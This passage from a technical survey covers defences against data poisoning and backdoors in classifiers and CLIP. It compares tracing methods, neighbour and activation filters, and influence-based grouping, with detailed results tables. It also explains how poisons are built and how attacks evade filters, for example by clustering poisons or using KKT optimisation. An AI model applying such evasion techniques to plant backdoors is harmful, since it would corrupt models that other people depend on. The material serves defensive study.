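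Hammoudeh and Lowd tested tracing on four published attacks, starting from one random victim each time. They measured the area under the precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged examples that are poisons, and recall, or the true-positive rate, is the share of poisons that the method flags. The area is roughly the average precision as the threshold loosens until it catches every poison. A random ranking would score below 2% on all four attacks. The averages in per cent were:

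| Attack | Influence functions | TracInCP | GAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burst of noise in recordings of spoken digits | 70.0 | 64.3 | 97.7 |
| Trigger in CIFAR-10 photographs | 9.1 | 51.9 | 91.5 |
| Clean-label poisons aimed at one CIFAR-10 photograph | 11.2 | 52.3 | 89.8 |
| Altered film reviews | 0.4 | 20.0 | 99.8 |

GAS is TracInCP with normalisation, so the difference between the last two columns shows the effect of normalisation. It also improved ordinary influence functions on every attack, generally by a factor of about ten.

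To undo an attack, Hammoudeh and Lowd remove the training examples with the most unusual scores, retrain, and repeat until the victim's label changes. This stopping rule guarantees success on that victim, so a better test is whether the attack still works on other inputs with the same trigger. When the procedure started from a single recording, the speech attack's success rate across all its targets fell from 100% to 4.7%. For the attack that used a trigger in photographs, the success rate fell from 90.5% to 11.9%. On average, the procedure removed at most 0.5% of the clean training data.

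Hammoudeh and Lowd also tried an adaptive attack that optimises clean-label poisons for a low GAS score as well as a wrong prediction. GAS's area under the curve fell only from 73% to 68%. The attack's two goals conflict, because the poisons must push the network towards the wrong label without appearing to. When they made the penalty on GAS ten times as heavy, the attack's success rate dropped from 63% to 5%. But optimising against normalised gradients takes so much memory that they could use only 40 poisons and four checkpoints, so an attacker with better hardware might do better.

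### Δ-Influence

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Δ-Influence*, keep the original influence scores and measure how they change when the victim changes. A journal version, *Delta-Influence*, followed in 2026. The method needs one affected test image and makes no assumptions about the type of attack:

1. Use EK-FAC to compute the influence of every training example on the affected image, with the wrong label that the model predicts.
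2. Make several altered versions of the image. Give each one a random new label, and flip, rotate, blur, warp or recolour it.
3. Compute all the influence scores again for each version, and subtract the original scores.
4. Flag a training example if its score falls by more than a threshold for all or nearly all of the versions.
5. Retrain the model without the flagged examples, or use a cheaper method to make it forget them.

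Suppose the threshold is a fall of 10 and there are eight versions. An example whose score falls by at least 30 for all eight gets flagged, but one whose score falls by 30 for five versions and rises for the other three does not.

A falling score here must mean that an example supports the image's label less than before. The paper's formula has Koh and Liang's minus sign, which would make the poisons' scores rise, so the description fits only if the sign is reversed.

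The last-layer formula suggests why the new label matters. Suppose the poisons made the model classify an image of a cat as "dog". The image's error points in a similar direction to the errors of the poisons, which are also labelled "dog". If the defender relabels the image as "ship", the "dog" component of its error changes sign, and the poisons that supported "dog" now count against "ship". If the alteration destroys the trigger instead, the image no longer resembles the poisons, and their scores fall towards zero.

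Clean photographs of dogs that resemble the victim also lose support when the victim's label changes, so relabelling alone causes many false alarms. Rotating or blurring the victim image changes which clean photographs it resembles, so few clean photographs lose support every time. For an attack with a visible patch on CIFAR-10, changing only the label found 97.5% of the poisons with a precision of 4.0%. Changing only the image found 68.9% with 14.4% precision, and changing both found 99.1% with 17.6% precision.

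### Two methods that look only at activations

Li and colleagues compared Δ-Influence with plain EK-FAC and TRAK scores, and with two established poison-detection methods that need neither influence scores nor a victim. These two methods examine activations in the last hidden layer, one class at a time. For example, among the images labelled "dog", poisoned images of cats with a trigger should have different activations from images of real dogs.

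Activation clustering, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2018, divides each class's activations into two groups. If the groups are clearly separate, it treats the smaller one as poisoned. Spectral signatures, which Tran, Li and Madry proposed in the same year, looks for the direction v in which a class's activations vary most. Each image with activations h gets the score

((h − μ) · v)²

where μ is the class mean, and the method removes the images with the highest scores. It works if the poisons are numerous and different enough to determine v. If the clean images vary more in some other way, such as between puppies and adult dogs, v may follow that difference instead. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that an attacker who adapts to such methods can try to hide the cluster.

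### How much poison each method found

The comparison used a ResNet-18 and three attacks. BadNets adds a small patch to the corner of an image and changes its label. The frequency trigger also changes labels but spreads a hard-to-see pattern over the whole image. Witches' Brew is a clean-label attack that makes faint changes to training images so that the model misclassifies one chosen test image. Li and colleagues poisoned 500 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. In CIFAR-100 they poisoned 350 for BadNets and 125 for the other two.

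The table gives the true-positive rate followed by the precision, both in per cent:

| Dataset | Method | Frequency trigger | Witches' Brew | BadNets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Spectral signatures | 88.3 / 1.3 | 96.8 / 1.4 | 88.3 / 3.6 |
| | Activation clustering | 99.1 / 2.2 | 93.4 / 2.1 | 94.9 / 2.2 |
| | TRAK | 70.6 / 1.4 | 49.8 / 1.0 | 93.6 / 1.9 |
| | EK-FAC | 100 / 2.9 | 17.4 / 0.8 | 67.1 / 2.8 |
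| | Δ-Influence | 100 / 13.3 | 19.4 / 3.3 | 99.1 / 17.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | Spectral signatures | 78.4 / 0.5 | 35.2 / 0.3 | 82.6 / 1.3 |
| | Activation clustering | 100 / 0.6 | 55.2 / 0.3 | 96.3 / 1.6 |
| | TRAK | 96.8 / 0.5 | 48.0 / 0.2 | 100 / 1.4 |
| | EK-FAC | 96.8 / 0.9 | 47.2 / 0.4 | 70.0 / 3.2 |
| | Δ-Influence | 100 / 2.9 | 62.4 / 2.1 | 96.9 / 37.3 |

Li and colleagues count an attack as removed if its success rate is below 5% after retraining without the flagged images. Δ-Influence removed the attack in all six cases, and Witches' Brew had a 0% success rate after retraining on both datasets. Activation clustering and EK-FAC each succeeded in three cases, and none of the remaining methods succeeded in more.

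The older methods' high true-positive rates come with many false positives. For the frequency trigger on CIFAR-10, activation clustering had a precision of 2.2%, which means it flagged about 22,500 images, or 45% of the training set. TRAK did no better than chance against Witches' Brew on CIFAR-10, since it found half of the poisons by flagging half of the data. Δ-Influence did much better on the frequency trigger, flagging about 3,800 images, but 3,300 of those were clean.

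The comparison may exaggerate Δ-Influence's advantage over activation clustering, which has to search all ten classes because it doesn't use the victim. All the poisons have the label that the model wrongly gives the victim, so a defender who knows the victim could search only that class. If the images flagged by activation clustering were spread evenly over the classes, searching only that class would raise its precision for the frequency trigger from 2.2% to about 22%, above the 13.3% for Δ-Influence. The published comparison doesn't include this variant.

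On CIFAR-10, Δ-Influence found only 97 of the 500 Witches' Brew poisons, and its AUC was 38%, worse than chance. Yet retraining without the flagged images removed the attack, while retraining without the other 403 poisons left it fully effective. Li and colleagues conclude that a few poisons cause nearly all of the attack's effect and that their method finds those few.

Another possible explanation is that the first retraining left out about 2,800 clean images that Δ-Influence had flagged, as well as the 97 poisons, while the second left out only poisons. Many of those clean images probably support the victim's wrong label, and removing them might have been enough to change the prediction. Retraining with only the 97 poisons removed would show whether removing the clean images made the difference. The 0% may also be based on as few as three predictions, because each run of this attack has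 just one victim and the results average three runs.

Li and colleagues chose each method's thresholds by searching for the best balance between detection and false alarms. This search requires some examples already known to be poisoned, which a defender would rarely have. They did not test an attack designed to evade Δ-Influence.

### What it costs to need a victim

Tracing can begin only after someone notices a wrong prediction and suspects an attack. Li and colleagues expect odd behaviour in deployment or deliberate stress tests to reveal victims. But a defender may never come across an input with the trigger, or the single image that an attack like Witches' Brew targets. By the time someone finds the first victim in deployment, the attack may already have done its harm.

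Δ-Influence is unreliable when it starts from a poisoned training image instead of a victim. When Li and colleagues started from a known Witches' Brew poison on CIFAR-10, the method found 8.4% of the poisons and the attack remained fully effective. On CIFAR-100, the same approach found 84% and removed the attack.

Tracing is more precise with more victims. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, Δ-Influence had a precision of 49.0% for BadNets with one victim and 67.2% with ten. The precision of plain EK-FAC rose from 22.1% to 48.9% when Li and colleagues combined its scores across ten victims using a similar counting rule. Both methods reduced the attack's success rate to below 2% in every case. With one victim, however, EK-FAC removed many more clean images, and the retrained model's accuracy was 68.7%, compared with 79.7% after Δ-Influence.

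Even a successful trace may reveal only one of several attacks. Lin and colleagues planted three backdoors at once, using 20 poisoned examples for each, and their method traced each victim to its own backdoor with 96% to 97% precision. A defender who had only one victim to trace would therefore leave the other two backdoors in the model.

Hammoudeh and Lowd tried to find the victims automatically. Their system, FIT, computes the GAS scores of the training examples for each test input the defender is concerned about. It then subtracts the median from each score and divides by a measure of spread that outliers barely affect. A victim should have an unusual number of very high scores, because each poison adds one. FIT therefore ranks the inputs by, for example, their tenth-highest score, in which case it may miss an attack with fewer than ten poisons.

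For the clean-label attack on CIFAR-10, the victim's mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1/rank) was 0.83, so the victim must have ranked first in at least about two thirds of the runs. With FIT, the defender does not have to recognise the wrong prediction, but the victim must still be among the inputs the defender examines.

Attackers can also target automatic tracing itself. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) observes that research on attribution rarely considers participants who manipulate the scores. Hammoudeh and Lowd did consider this, and in one of their backdoors, a trigger makes the network classify cars as dogs. They added the trigger to real photographs of dogs, which the network already classified correctly. The poisons strongly supported these correct answers, so FIT mistook the photographs for victims in 5% to 20% of cases, depending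 on the trigger.

The removal procedure then deleted training data until the network's answer changed from correct to wrong. By that point it had discarded 28% to 51% of the clean data, and the network's accuracy had fallen by 6 to 21 percentage points. Hammoudeh and Lowd suggest limiting how much data the procedure may remove before a person steps in.

Someone who inspects the flagged images might also recognise the attack. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) links a wrong prediction to specific regions of training images, which can expose a patch the model has learned to rely on. This would help less with the frequency trigger or Witches' Brew, whose changes people can hardly see. The simplest safeguard against a false victim is to have a person confirm that the prediction is wrong before the system deletes anything.

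## Can distances find poisoned training examples, alone or with influence?

Distance filters don't need a known attack target, so a defender can run them on the whole training set before anyone has noticed an attack. They remove examples whose positions in the embedding space look suspicious. This works well when the poisons are scattered or sit among examples of another class, but an attacker who expects such a filter can arrange the poisons to pass it. Other methods search for neighbours among gradients or influence scores, but it is unclear from published comparisons how much combining distances with influence helps.

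### Two kinds of filter

The k-th neighbour filter measures the distance from each training example to its k-th nearest neighbour and removes the examples with the largest distances. If most emails are at a distance of about 2 from their fifth nearest neighbour, an email at a distance of 9 from its fifth nearest neighbour would be among the first removed. The filter does not use labels.

The label-vote filter removes an example if its label is not the most common one among its k nearest neighbours. Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019) designed it in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* to counter feature-collision attacks like the one in *Poison Frogs!*. The attacker alters a photograph of a frog until its embedding nearly matches that of a chosen airplane. The photograph still looks like a frog and is labelled "frog", but its neighbours are airplanes. A model trained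 on it learns to extend the frogs' region around the poison, and so classifies the chosen airplane as a frog.

The number of neighbours that vote, k, must be large enough that the other poisons can't form a majority. If five poisons surround the airplane, the three nearest neighbours of any one of them may all be poisons, and the filter would keep it. Among its ten nearest neighbours, at most four can be poisons, so at least six should be airplanes. Peri and colleagues therefore expect the filter to work when k is more than twice the number of poisons. They recommend setting k to between one and two times the number of examples in a class, since a defender doesn't know how many poisons there are.

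In their first test, they attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier with 16 sets of 50 poisons. The filter found 799 of the 800 poisons and removed 0.6% of the clean images. The second test used the convex polytope attack, which surrounds the target with several poisons instead of moving each one onto it. The victim adapted an existing network to about 500 new images, five of them poisoned. Across 102 such sets, the filter found all 510 poisons and removed 4.3% of the clean images. No attack succeeded after filtering in either test. A simpler filter that removed the images furthest from the centre of their class found only 395 of the 800 poisons in the first test. It found 509 of the 510 in the second, but removed 9.1% of the clean images.

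In both tests, the embeddings came from a network that had been trained only on clean images. A network trained on the poisons might learn to place them near other examples of their labelled class, and the vote would then keep them. The defender therefore needs a trustworthy network before filtering starts.

The vote also depends on the size of the target's class. Peri and colleagues found that the filter became less reliable when that class had less than about 70% as many examples as the others. Copying its examples until the classes were equal restored nearly perfect protection. *Bullseye Polytope* (2020), which describes a stronger version of the convex polytope attack, reports that most poisons pass the filter when they outnumber the examples in the target's class. The filter also works less well if the target belongs to none of the training classes, and then there are no examples of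 its class to copy.

### Poisons placed close together

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, developed three attacks that pass the k-th neighbour filter and four others. The other filters remove examples that

- lie far from the centre of their class,
- lie far from that centre along the line joining the two class centres,
- have a high loss, or
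- lie far outside the few directions in which most of the data vary.

These attacks aim to raise the error on ordinary test inputs, not to plant a backdoor or change one chosen prediction. The attacker could add poisoned examples equal to 3% of the clean training set, and the defender removed 5% of each class.

The k-th neighbour filter was the easiest to evade. Koh and colleagues set k to 5, so if six poisons lie at the same point, the fifth neighbour of each is at a distance of zero and the filter ranks them as the most normal examples in the data. Concentrating the poisons also helps against two of the other filters. The model is more likely to fit a group of similar examples than a single one, which lowers their loss, and the main directions of variation are more likely to include the group. Concentrated poisons should also have low self-influence, like poisons that share a trigger.

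Koh and colleagues proved that grouping the poisons need not weaken the attack. For logistic regression or a support vector machine (another linear classifier) with two classes, an attacker can get the same trained model using copies of two poisons, one in each class. This requires the set of points that pass the filters to be convex for each class. If a defender deletes exact duplicates, the attacker can get around this by adding a little random noise to each copy.

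The two filters based on class centres are harder to fool, because 3% of the data can hardly move a centre. The attacks therefore search only among positions that these filters allow. Koh and colleagues found that removing the k-th neighbour filter would have made no difference to their attacks, but the limit on distance from the class centre was essential.

### An attack computed with influence functions

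One of the three attacks uses influence functions to place the poisons. The influence score I(z, t) depends on the features of the training example z, so an attacker can calculate how a small increase in each feature would change the score. The attack moves each poison in the direction that makes it more harmful to the test inputs, then returns it to the nearest position that the filters allow. It then retrains the model and repeats these steps many times.

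This is slow because every round needs an inverse-Hessian product. The KKT attack, named after the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions for an optimum, avoids the inverse Hessian by first choosing bad parameters for the model to learn. It then looks for poisons whose gradients cancel those of the clean data at these parameters. Training gradients cancel at a minimum, so a linear model trained on the mixture will learn roughly those parameters. The min-max attack considers only permitted examples that a model with the chosen bad parameters would fit well, and repeatedly adds the one that the current model fits worst.

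The table gives the test error in per cent with 3% poison, under whichever of the five filters protected the model best. Enron is a collection of emails that the model sorts into spam and normal, and IMDB is a collection of film reviews:

| Attack | Enron | IMDB | Time to reach 17% error on Enron |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9 | 11.9 | |
| Influence | 18.3 | too slow to run | 286 minutes |
| KKT | 22.5 | 27.8 | 27 seconds |
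| Min-max | 23.7 | 29.2 | 28 minutes |

The influence attack reached about 21% on Enron when it also updated its estimate of what the filters would allow after each round.

These results come from linear models, and Koh and colleagues leave open whether the attacks would work on neural networks. They also assume that the attacker knows the clean training data, the test data, the training procedure and the filters. The attacks did less damage on images, raising the error from 1% to 8% on photographs of dogs and fish and having almost no effect on a classifier of handwritten 1s and 7s. When the defender trained with a different loss function than the attacker expected, filtering out examples with high loss prevented much of the damage.

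Even so, the attacks disprove the assumption that poison must look unusual. A larger k would make it harder to hide poisons in a cluster. On Enron, 3% is about 124 poisons, or about 62 in each of two equal clusters, so a filter with k = 100 would include neighbours from outside a poison's own cluster. The attacker would then have to place the poisons closer to clean data or use more of them.

### Searching small batches for sparse neighbourhoods

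A defender can also break up clusters by comparing each example with a small random sample instead of the whole training set. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) used this approach on CLIP, a type of model that learns from images and captions collected from the web. CLIP training gives an image and its caption similar embeddings. It uses no class labels, so a defender can't take a label vote. In the simplest attack, the attacker adds a small patch to some images and changes their captions to describe a banana. Poisoning 0.01% of the data was enough for the patch to work every time.

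Huang and colleagues had about 2.3 million image-caption pairs, so a poisoning rate of 0.01% gives about 230 poisons. In the full set, all 16 nearest neighbours of a poison could be other poisons. They therefore compared each image with a random batch of about 2,000 pairs, which contains 0.2 poisons on average. There is about an 81% chance that everything else in the batch is clean, in which case a poison lies far from its neighbours.

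One of their scores is simply the distance to the 16th neighbour. Another, the simplified local outlier factor (SLOF), compares this distance with the same distance for each of the neighbours. Write d(q) for the distance from q to its k-th neighbour:

SLOF(q) = average over the k neighbours o of d(q) / d(o)

If d(q) is 0.9 and d is 0.6 for every neighbour, the score is 1.5, so q lies in a sparser place than its neighbours. A third score raises each ratio to the power of the neighbour's local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), because the volume around a point grows faster with distance in more dimensions. With an LID of 10, a ratio of 1.5 becomes about 58.

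With a ResNet-50 as the image encoder, the distance to the 16th nearest neighbour detected ten attacks with AUCs of 96.8% to almost 100%. With a vision transformer instead, eight of the ten AUCs were above 91%. The other two were 69.2% and 78.3%, on attacks that succeeded only 19% and 36% of the time, so the model had hardly learned those backdoors. Huang and colleagues suggest filtering the data with a ResNet and then training any encoder on what remains.

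They also varied the share of poisoned data for the patch attack. The AUCs, in per cent, were:

| Share of poison | Distance to k-th neighbour | SLOF | LID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.3 |
| 0.1% | 100.0 | 100.0 | 69.8 |
| 1% | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.3 |
| 5% | 100.0 | 99.9 | 0.0 |
| 10% | 95.4 | 63.0 | 1.2 |
| 10%, with k = 256 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |

When 10% of the data is poisoned, a batch contains about 200 poisons, enough to make up all of a poison's 16 nearest neighbours but not all of its 256 nearest. At 5%, a batch contains about 100, yet the distance to the 16th neighbour still separates the poisons perfectly. These poisons must therefore be further from one another than clean images usually are. An attacker who made them nearly identical, as Koh and colleagues did, could probably hide them while poisoning a smaller share of the data. But for a batch to contain 17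 poisons on average, the attacker would need to poison about 0.8% of the data, or 19,000 pairs. Huang and colleagues estimate that poisoning a web dataset costs about $10 for 0.01% of the data and $10,000 for 0.1%.

The ranking from LID, which is also used to detect attacks at test time, reverses completely. An AUC near zero means that almost every poison has a lower LID than almost every clean image. A poison that is the only one in its batch has only distant neighbours, all at similar distances, which gives it a high LID. If a second poison appears nearby, the LID drops sharply. In the earlier example with four neighbours, moving the nearest one from 0.9 to 0.1 lowers the LID from 22.6 to 1.7. A defender who doesn't know how much poison there is therefore can't tell whether to remove the examples with high LID or those with low LID.

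To test the filter as a defence, Huang and colleagues removed the 10% of images with the highest scores and retrained. The attack success rate fell below 1% for seven of nine attacks and to 10% and 15% for the other two, while accuracy on clean images hardly changed. Scoring the whole dataset took 15 minutes on four graphics processors.

The same method found a backdoor that nobody had planted. The original dataset contained 798 similar pictures of a birthday cake, all with the same caption. The trigger that Huang and colleagues reconstructed from them worked on 92% of test images for their own model and 99% for a published one. In a search of the full dataset, pictures this similar would have been one another's nearest neighbours, so they might have looked normal.

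### Starting from a few verified examples

The filters described so far have to guess what poison looks like. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, describe a method of the same name, which assumes that someone has already inspected a few training examples and confirmed which are clean and which are poisoned. In the main tests on CIFAR-10, it used two clean images from each of the ten classes and two poisons, 22 images in total. Training a classifier on so few would lead to overfitting, so SAGE compares the other training images with them directly:

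1. Train an embedding network on a separate dataset, CIFAR-100, so that images of the same class lie close together.
2. Compute the cosine similarity sⱼ between a training image and each verified image j.
3. Give each verified image the weight exp(τsⱼ), where τ is a constant learned in step 1.
4. Remove the training image if the verified poisons have at least half of the total weight.

If τ is 10, a verified image gets 2.7 times as much weight as one whose similarity is 0.1 lower. The score therefore depends mainly on the closest verified images, much as in a nearest-neighbour classifier.

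Han and colleagues compared SAGE with several filters, including the label vote, on three attacks with 500 poisons each. The table shows their results when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 16 of 255 steps. The success rates are in per cent and come from 20 trials:

| Attack | Success, no filter | Label vote: poisons found | Label vote: success | SAGE: poisons found | SAGE: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
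| Feature collision | 25 | 85 | 10 | 497 | 0 |
| Bullseye Polytope | 100 | 176 | 0 | 496 | 0 |
| Witches' Brew | 95 | 39 | 10 | 480 | 5 |

SAGE removed between 769 and 897 images in these tests, so more than half of what it removed was poison.

The label vote found fewer than half of the poisons, although it had found more than 99% in Peri and colleagues' tests, probably because the attacks differed. For their feature-collision test, Peri and colleagues blended a faint copy of the target into each poison and set no firm limit on the changes, so the poisons could move all the way into the target's class. Poisons with a strict limit may stay among images of their own class, where the vote would miss them. Han and colleagues' other results support this explanation, since the number of Bullseye Polytope poisons found rose from 65 to 219 as the limit rose from 8 to 22 steps.

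Yet the label vote stopped most of the attacks, perhaps because it found the poisons that had moved furthest, which are probably the most dangerous. For Witches' Brew, some of the protection may instead have come from a difference in the retraining. The label vote removed only 225 of 50,000 images, but the retrained model's accuracy was 90.1%, compared with 94.9% without a filter. Removing so few images should not lower accuracy by almost five percentage points, so the retraining probably differed in some other way. Retraining in the same way without removing any images would show how much of the protection came from the filter.

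SAGE was less effective in other tests. On Tiny ImageNet, it found 126 of 250 poisons and reduced the success rate of Bullseye Polytope from 30% to 10%. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the success rates of four clean-label backdoor attacks from about 90% or more to between 13% and 46%.

SAGE also needs known poisoned examples, which are hard to find. Han and colleagues cite a study in which professional inspectors missed more than 86% of poisons that looked correctly labelled. If 1% of the images are poisoned and an inspector recognises 14% of those, finding two poisons takes about 1,400 inspections on average. A tracing method such as Δ-Influence could narrow the search if a victim is known, though Han and colleagues did not test this. The choice of clean examples also matters. SAGE removed roughly ten times as many clean images when Han and colleagues picked these examples at random instead of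 taking two from each class.

SAGE has not been tested against an adaptive attack. Han and colleagues point out that an attacker could make the poisons less similar to one another, so that two verified poisons would reveal little about the rest. They expect this to make each poison less effective, but leave testing it to future work.

### Groups with high mutual influence

None of these filters uses influence scores. Some methods use influence first and then a different check, as *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* does for text summarisers. Sun, Li and colleagues (2021), in *A General Framework for Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Influence Graph*, instead use influence as a measure of closeness. They reason that the model learns the same rule from poisons with the same kind of trigger, so removing one poison should affect the prediction for another more than removing one clean example affects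 the prediction for another clean example.

Their method computes the influence of every training example on every other one, and links each pair with a strength equal to the average of the two influences. It then looks for the group of examples with the highest average link strength. The defender has to specify the group's size in advance, because otherwise the best group would always be the most strongly linked pair. Finding the exact best group of a given size is infeasible, so the method builds a group by repeatedly merging smaller ones.

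The table shows the attack success rates, in per cent, on CIFAR-10 with 5% poison after each method had removed its suspects and the model had been retrained:

| Trigger | No defence | Activation clustering | Influence of single examples | Influence graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small coloured shape | 93.4 | 3.8 | 5.4 | 2.1 |
| A natural feature of the image | 93.4 | 85.6 | 82.6 | 41.1 |
| A different pattern for each image | 93.4 | 90.5 | 84.3 | 57.2 |
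| A mixture of two images | 93.4 | 85.4 | 75.5 | 34.7 |

The third method is an early version of Hammoudeh and Lowd's. All the methods work against a simple trigger, but only the influence graph does much against other triggers, and between a third and more than half of those attacks still succeed after it is used. The gap was wider for text. When the trigger was a particular sentence structure in film reviews, 84% of attacks succeeded after activation clustering, 77% after the single-example method and 15% after the influence graph.

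These comparisons suggest that grouping by influence works better than using activations or single-example influence. But the rival methods differ from the influence graph in more than one respect, so the comparisons are not an ablation. Sun and colleagues varied only the share of poisoned data and the number of trigger words. They did not run their group search on links based on embedding similarity, which would show whether the gain comes from influence or from searching for groups.

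In theory, the method could also struggle with a large group of poisons, because the links within the group are weak. In the earlier model with one weight, removing one of k poisons lowers the output for another by about 1/(k + 1)², which is 0.11 for two poisons but only 0.002 for 20. The method can still work if the links between clean examples are even weaker, as seems to have been the case in the tests on film reviews. When the share of poison rose from 1% to 20%, the attack's success rate after filtering rose only from 4.1% to 5.4% for an inserted word and from 15.5% to 19.9% for the sentence structure.

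Computation is a greater obstacle. CIFAR-10 has 1.25 billion pairs of training images, and the number of steps in the group search is proportional to the cube of the number of images. With 5% poison, the search takes about six trillion steps. A defender also rarely knows how many images are poisoned.

### Isolated examples in gradient space

*Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) looks for the opposite pattern. Its method, EPIC, removes examples whose gradients have no close neighbours. In the last layer, an example's gradient is its error times its embedding, so two gradients are close only if both factors are similar. A neighbour search among gradients therefore applies a distance to the same quantities that an influence score uses, without needing an inverse Hessian.

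Yang and colleagues start from the observation that only some poisons matter. For Witches' Brew, they tried different combinations of 500 poisons and found that about 8% were responsible for the attack's success. This supports Li and colleagues' conclusion that a few poisons cause nearly all of that attack's effect. When the victim retrained only the last layer of an existing network, the share of poisons responsible was about 90%.

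They explain this by how the attack works, which is to alter each image so that its gradient resembles that of the target with the wrong label. With small changes to the pixels, this succeeds for only a few images. During training, the gradients of these effective poisons move away from their own class and towards the target. Each starts from a different image and takes a different path, so early in training the poisons are not close to one another or to clean examples.

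EPIC chooses typical examples, called medoids, from each class and assigns every other example to the medoid with the closest gradient. It drops medoids that have no other examples assigned to them, because they are isolated. EPIC starts after a short initial period of training and repeats these steps as training continues.

Yang and colleagues compared EPIC with dropping the examples that had the highest loss or the lowest confidence. Both alternatives removed more clean examples and failed to eliminate the effective poisons, so the size of the error is not enough by itself to identify them. The comparison doesn't test whether gradients are better than embeddings, which would require running the same medoid search on embeddings alone.

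In later tests by Han and colleagues, EPIC discarded many clean images. For the two attacks on an existing network, it found 374 to 481 of the 500 poisons but removed about 9,200 images, or 18% of the training set. For Witches' Brew, it removed about 40% of the training set and found fewer than 60 poisons on average, whereas a random selection of the same size would have included about 200. The attack's success rate still fell from 75–100% to 5–10%.

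EPIC may have removed the roughly 8% of poisons that mattered, but Han and colleagues did not check which those were. Discarding so many clean images might also have changed the prediction for the target. The unexplained loss of accuracy after retraining affects these results too.

The influence graph and EPIC rely on opposite assumptions about poisons. Examples with a common trigger should support one another and form a group, while clean-label poisons made from different images may be isolated. A defender who doesn't know the type of attack can't tell which pattern to look for, and using both methods would remove more clean data than using one.

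### Gradients and local dimensionality

COLLIDER, which Dolatabadi and colleagues proposed in 2022, combines gradient-based selection of training examples with LID. The two signals could complement each other, since gradients depend on how the model fits an example and LID depends on how the example's neighbours are spaced. However, Huang and colleagues' results raise doubts about LID, which ranked poisons as the most suspicious examples when they made up 0.01% of the data but as the least suspicious at 1% and above. According to Huang and colleagues, backdoor attacks on ordinary classifiers usually poison 1% to 10% of the data.

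Those results may not apply directly to COLLIDER, which compares each example with others of the same class, whereas Huang and colleagues used random batches without classes. But they mean that an ablation at a single poisoning rate could be misleading, because LID might help the gradient-based selection at one rate and hinder it at another. A fair test would run each signal alone, and both together, at several rates.

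## When are influence estimates unreliable?

Influence scores are calculated from the slope and curvature of the loss at the trained parameters, which can be a poor guide to the effects of retraining for several reasons. Some errors change which examples score highest, while others scale all the scores up or down together, which does little harm to a detector that only uses the top of the list.

### Examples with high leverage

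In the data set of three points, removing the first point changed the slope by 0.133, and the influence formula predicted 0.111. The formula is much less accurate for the third point, (2, 4). Its gradient is −2(4 − 3.333) = −1.333, so the predicted change is −1.333/6 = −0.222. Without this point, the line has a slope of 1 and passes through the two identical points, so the true change is −0.667, three times the estimate.

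The formula divides by the total curvature, which is the sum of x² over all three points. This sum is 6, but removing the third point leaves only 2. A point's leverage, h, is its share of the total curvature, which is 4/6 = 2/3 for the third point. Dividing the estimate by 1 − h accounts for the lost curvature and gives −0.222/(1/3) = −0.667, the true change. The first point has a leverage of 1/6, so the same correction changes its estimate from 0.111 to 0.133.

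The correction gives the exact slope but not the exact change in loss. The formula predicts that removing the third point raises the loss on that point by 0.296, but the true rise is 1.778. Using the corrected slope gives 0.889, half the true rise. This estimate leaves out the other half because the loss rises faster as the line moves away from the point.

Uneven leverage can also put examples in the wrong order. An example with a leverage of 0.1 and an estimated effect of 0.3 would rank above the third point, whose estimated effect is 0.222. But the example's true effect would be 0.333, half that of the third point.

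In least-squares regression, the examples' leverages add up to the number of parameters. A model with 500 parameters and 1,000 examples therefore has an average leverage of 0.5, and an example with that leverage has twice the effect the formula predicts. This is why the error grows as the number of parameters approaches the number of examples.

Rubinstein and Hopkins apply the correction to logistic regression, where an example with features x and predicted probability p has the leverage

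h = p(1 − p) xᵀH⁻¹x

Here H is the sum of the training examples' Hessians, not their average. The corrected estimate is called a rescaled influence function. The estimated effect of removing several examples is the sum of their corrected effects.

They tested this on five classification tasks with images, emails and sounds, removing 0.1% to 5% of the training examples and refitting the model. Ordinary influence functions typically underestimated the resulting changes, while the rescaled ones estimated them closely in almost every case. On film reviews with 512 features each, the ordinary estimates were accurate when reviews greatly outnumbered features, and became less accurate as the number of reviews fell. On photographs of dogs and fish, with 2,048 features and only 1,800 examples, the ordinary estimates were accurate only with a strong penalty on large parameters.

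If all examples have similar leverage, the correction multiplies every score by about the same factor, so the order stays the same. Rubinstein and Hopkins give this as the reason influence functions often rank sets of examples correctly while underestimating their effects. For photographs of cats and dogs, however, the order of the sets was wrong, and the relation between estimated and true effects depended on how they had chosen the images to remove.

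Rubinstein and Hopkins also planted a simple poison in a classifier of cars and trucks by adding a mislabelled test image to the training set, such as a car labelled "truck". Ordinary influence functions underestimated how much removing the image would change the model's prediction for that image, and the rescaled estimates were much closer. An attacker could exploit this underestimate to hide a poison from a defender who uses ordinary influence functions. Rubinstein and Hopkins don't expect rescaling to be a secure defence against poisoning in general, and they tested it only on logistic regression.

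Rescaling helps less with groups of similar examples. Removing both identical points from the data set of three raises the slope by 0.333. The ordinary estimates add up to only 0.222 and the rescaled ones to 0.267, because each estimate is calculated with the other point still in the data. Rubinstein and Hopkins prove that the sum is accurate when the removed examples pull the parameters in nearly unrelated directions, but poisons with a common trigger all pull in the same direction. In the earlier model with 20 poisons and one weight, each poison has a leverage of 1/21, so rescaling raises its estimated effect by only 5%, far too little to reveal the whole group's effect.

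### Deep networks

The derivation of the influence formula assumes that the parameters are at a minimum and that the loss curves upwards in every direction. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) measured how well the estimates agree with retraining when this assumption fails. Its main measure was the Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings. It is 1 if the order is the same, 0 if the rankings are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

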